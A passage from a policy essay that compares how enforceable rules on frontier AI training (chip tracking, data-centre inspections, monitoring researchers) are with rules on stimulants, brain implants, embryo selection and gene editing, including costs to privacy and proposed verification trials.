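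*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes other ways the chokepoint could disappear. Chip production could spread to more countries, although new manufacturing methods have usually taken decades to mature. A dangerous model could cause a more sudden problem, because training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards, and its owner cannot prove that no copies remain. Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to act now to preserve their ability to restrain AI, even if they never use it. That is reasonable insurance against being wrong about the danger. Opponents of a ban may still object, because a government that already tracks every chip could impose a ban much more easily.

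### Prescriptions, operations and embryos

Regulators can limit stimulants early in their supply. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a model for limiting chips. Doctors then prescribe the drugs and pharmacies record each sale, so officials can spot a doctor who prescribes far more than other doctors do, but they can't see a student giving a pill to a roommate.

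A university could test students instead. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 students had recently taken a stimulant without a prescription, and that a test caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 users and 99 innocent students. The university would have to investigate all 189, and some would have to reveal a medical condition to clear themselves.

Brain implants would be much easier to police. Inserting one takes a surgeon and a well-equipped hospital, the electrodes show up on an X-ray, and the user may need technical support for years. Regulators should be able to control access through surgeons and hospitals for as long as implants require surgery.

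Embryo selection requires IVF, so regulators can enforce rules on it at the clinics. The United States has about 500 IVF clinics, and other countries have thousands more. Inspectors can examine a clinic's equipment and laboratory records, but they cannot tell from a child's DNA whether the parents selected the embryo, because selection changes nothing in the embryo and the same one could have resulted from ordinary conception.

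A high polygenic score is poor evidence of selection. Among ten embryos, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above what the parents' genes predict. About 6% of unselected children would score at least that high, compared with 47% of those selected from ten. If parents had used selection for one child in 1,000, the chance that a child with such a score was one of them would be

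(0.001 × 0.47) / (0.001 × 0.47 + 0.999 × 0.06) ≈ 0.8%.

Investigators would therefore need records from the clinic or the testing company. When patients send the data abroad themselves, as some in Britain do, the clinic's records may show nothing unusual.

Editing can leave evidence in the child's DNA. A laboratory can compare the child's DNA with both parents' and look for changes that neither parent carries. Every child has dozens of new mutations, so one change is weak evidence of editing. But natural mutations are scattered across about three billion letters of DNA, so several changes that matched known useful variants would be very hard to explain by chance. He Jiankui's edits left small insertions and deletions at the site he targeted.

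A genetic test can't establish who edited an embryo or in which country. Investigators would also need a reason to suspect a particular family, and by then no penalty could undo the edit.

### Treatment abroad

Patients can avoid a national rule by travelling to a country without one. R. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, has warned of "genome-editing tourism" and told NPR that it was her "fear for what comes next". Unregulated clinics might open where the rules are loose and attract patients before anyone knows whether editing is safe. Patients who then went home would be hard to follow up.

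In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, reported the birth of a boy after mitochondrial replacement, a technique Britain had legalised the year before. American rules did not allow the procedure, and his team had transferred the embryo in Mexico. The FDA told Zhang in 2017 to stop marketing the technique, but it has no authority over clinics in Mexico.

A country can punish its own citizens for what they do abroad. In 2024, Italy extended its surrogacy ban to citizens who use surrogates abroad, with penalties of up to two years in prison. But prosecutors may struggle to get evidence from a country where the treatment is legal, and imprisoning parents could harm the child the law was meant to protect. A national ban on gene editing might also mostly restrain people who cannot afford to travel.

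AI developers can move abroad too, or rent computers there, but a frontier data centre in any country needs chips from the same few makers. A small group of chip-producing countries could therefore do much to enforce a rule on AI. Enforcing a rule on editing needs cooperation from almost every country with IVF clinics, because an editing clinic uses equipment and chemicals that laboratories all over the world already have.

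### The cost of watching

Enforcing a rule on frontier AI training would mean watching a few large companies and perhaps several hundred to a thousand large data centres, while enforcing rules on enhancement would mean watching thousands of clinics and, for drugs, millions of users.

In data centres, the main risk is to commercial and military secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that inspections could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit checks to very large computing projects and be cautious about equipment that can shut chips down as well as monitor them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of such equipment.

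Restricting research would intrude more on individuals. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They propose monitoring these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Someone developing a more efficient algorithm for weather forecasts might have to prove that it would not also help train a banned model. Some researchers would probably avoid even lawful work that might get them into trouble.

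Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think an AI race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule because as few as one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but much weaker for someone who thinks it is decades away, because the surveillance would start now.

Monitoring would also intrude more on privacy as the threshold falls. Inspectors would first have to watch large data centres, then small ones and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable, and give this as a reason to restrict research early.

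Enforcement in medicine would mean checking prescriptions, embryos and children's DNA. Parents have objected to far less intrusive practices, and in 2009 Texas agreed to destroy more than five million newborn blood samples after families sued the state for storing them without consent. Testing every newborn for edits would mean collecting genetic data on millions of children to find a few edited children, who would have done nothing wrong themselves. Inspecting clinics would be much less intrusive but would miss treatment abroad.

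### Testing the inspectors

A trial between rival states would do more than further designs to show whether AI verification is possible. A good precedent is the 1988 trial in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to check that they could verify a limit on the size of tests. Both countries ratified the treaty containing that limit in 1990.

The United States and China could test inspections by each opening one commercial data centre to the other's inspectors. On randomly chosen days, the host would run a harmless job that broke the agreed rules, and the inspectors would try to identify those days. The two sides would count missed violations and false alarms, and check whether the inspectors had learned any secrets. Even if the inspectors caught all 20 of 20 violations, their true success rate could be as low as about 86%, because inspectors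 with that rate would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trial would also not show whether inspectors could find an undeclared data centre.

Regulators could measure whether clinics comply with enhancement rules by sending trained actors to a random sample of clinics to ask for a forbidden service, such as help choosing an embryo for intelligence, and by auditing the records of another random sample. Comparing countries that inspect clinics often with countries that rarely do would suggest whether inspections change what clinics do. Researchers could estimate how many patients go abroad for forbidden services by surveying patients with the randomised-response method that Franke and colleagues used with surgeons.
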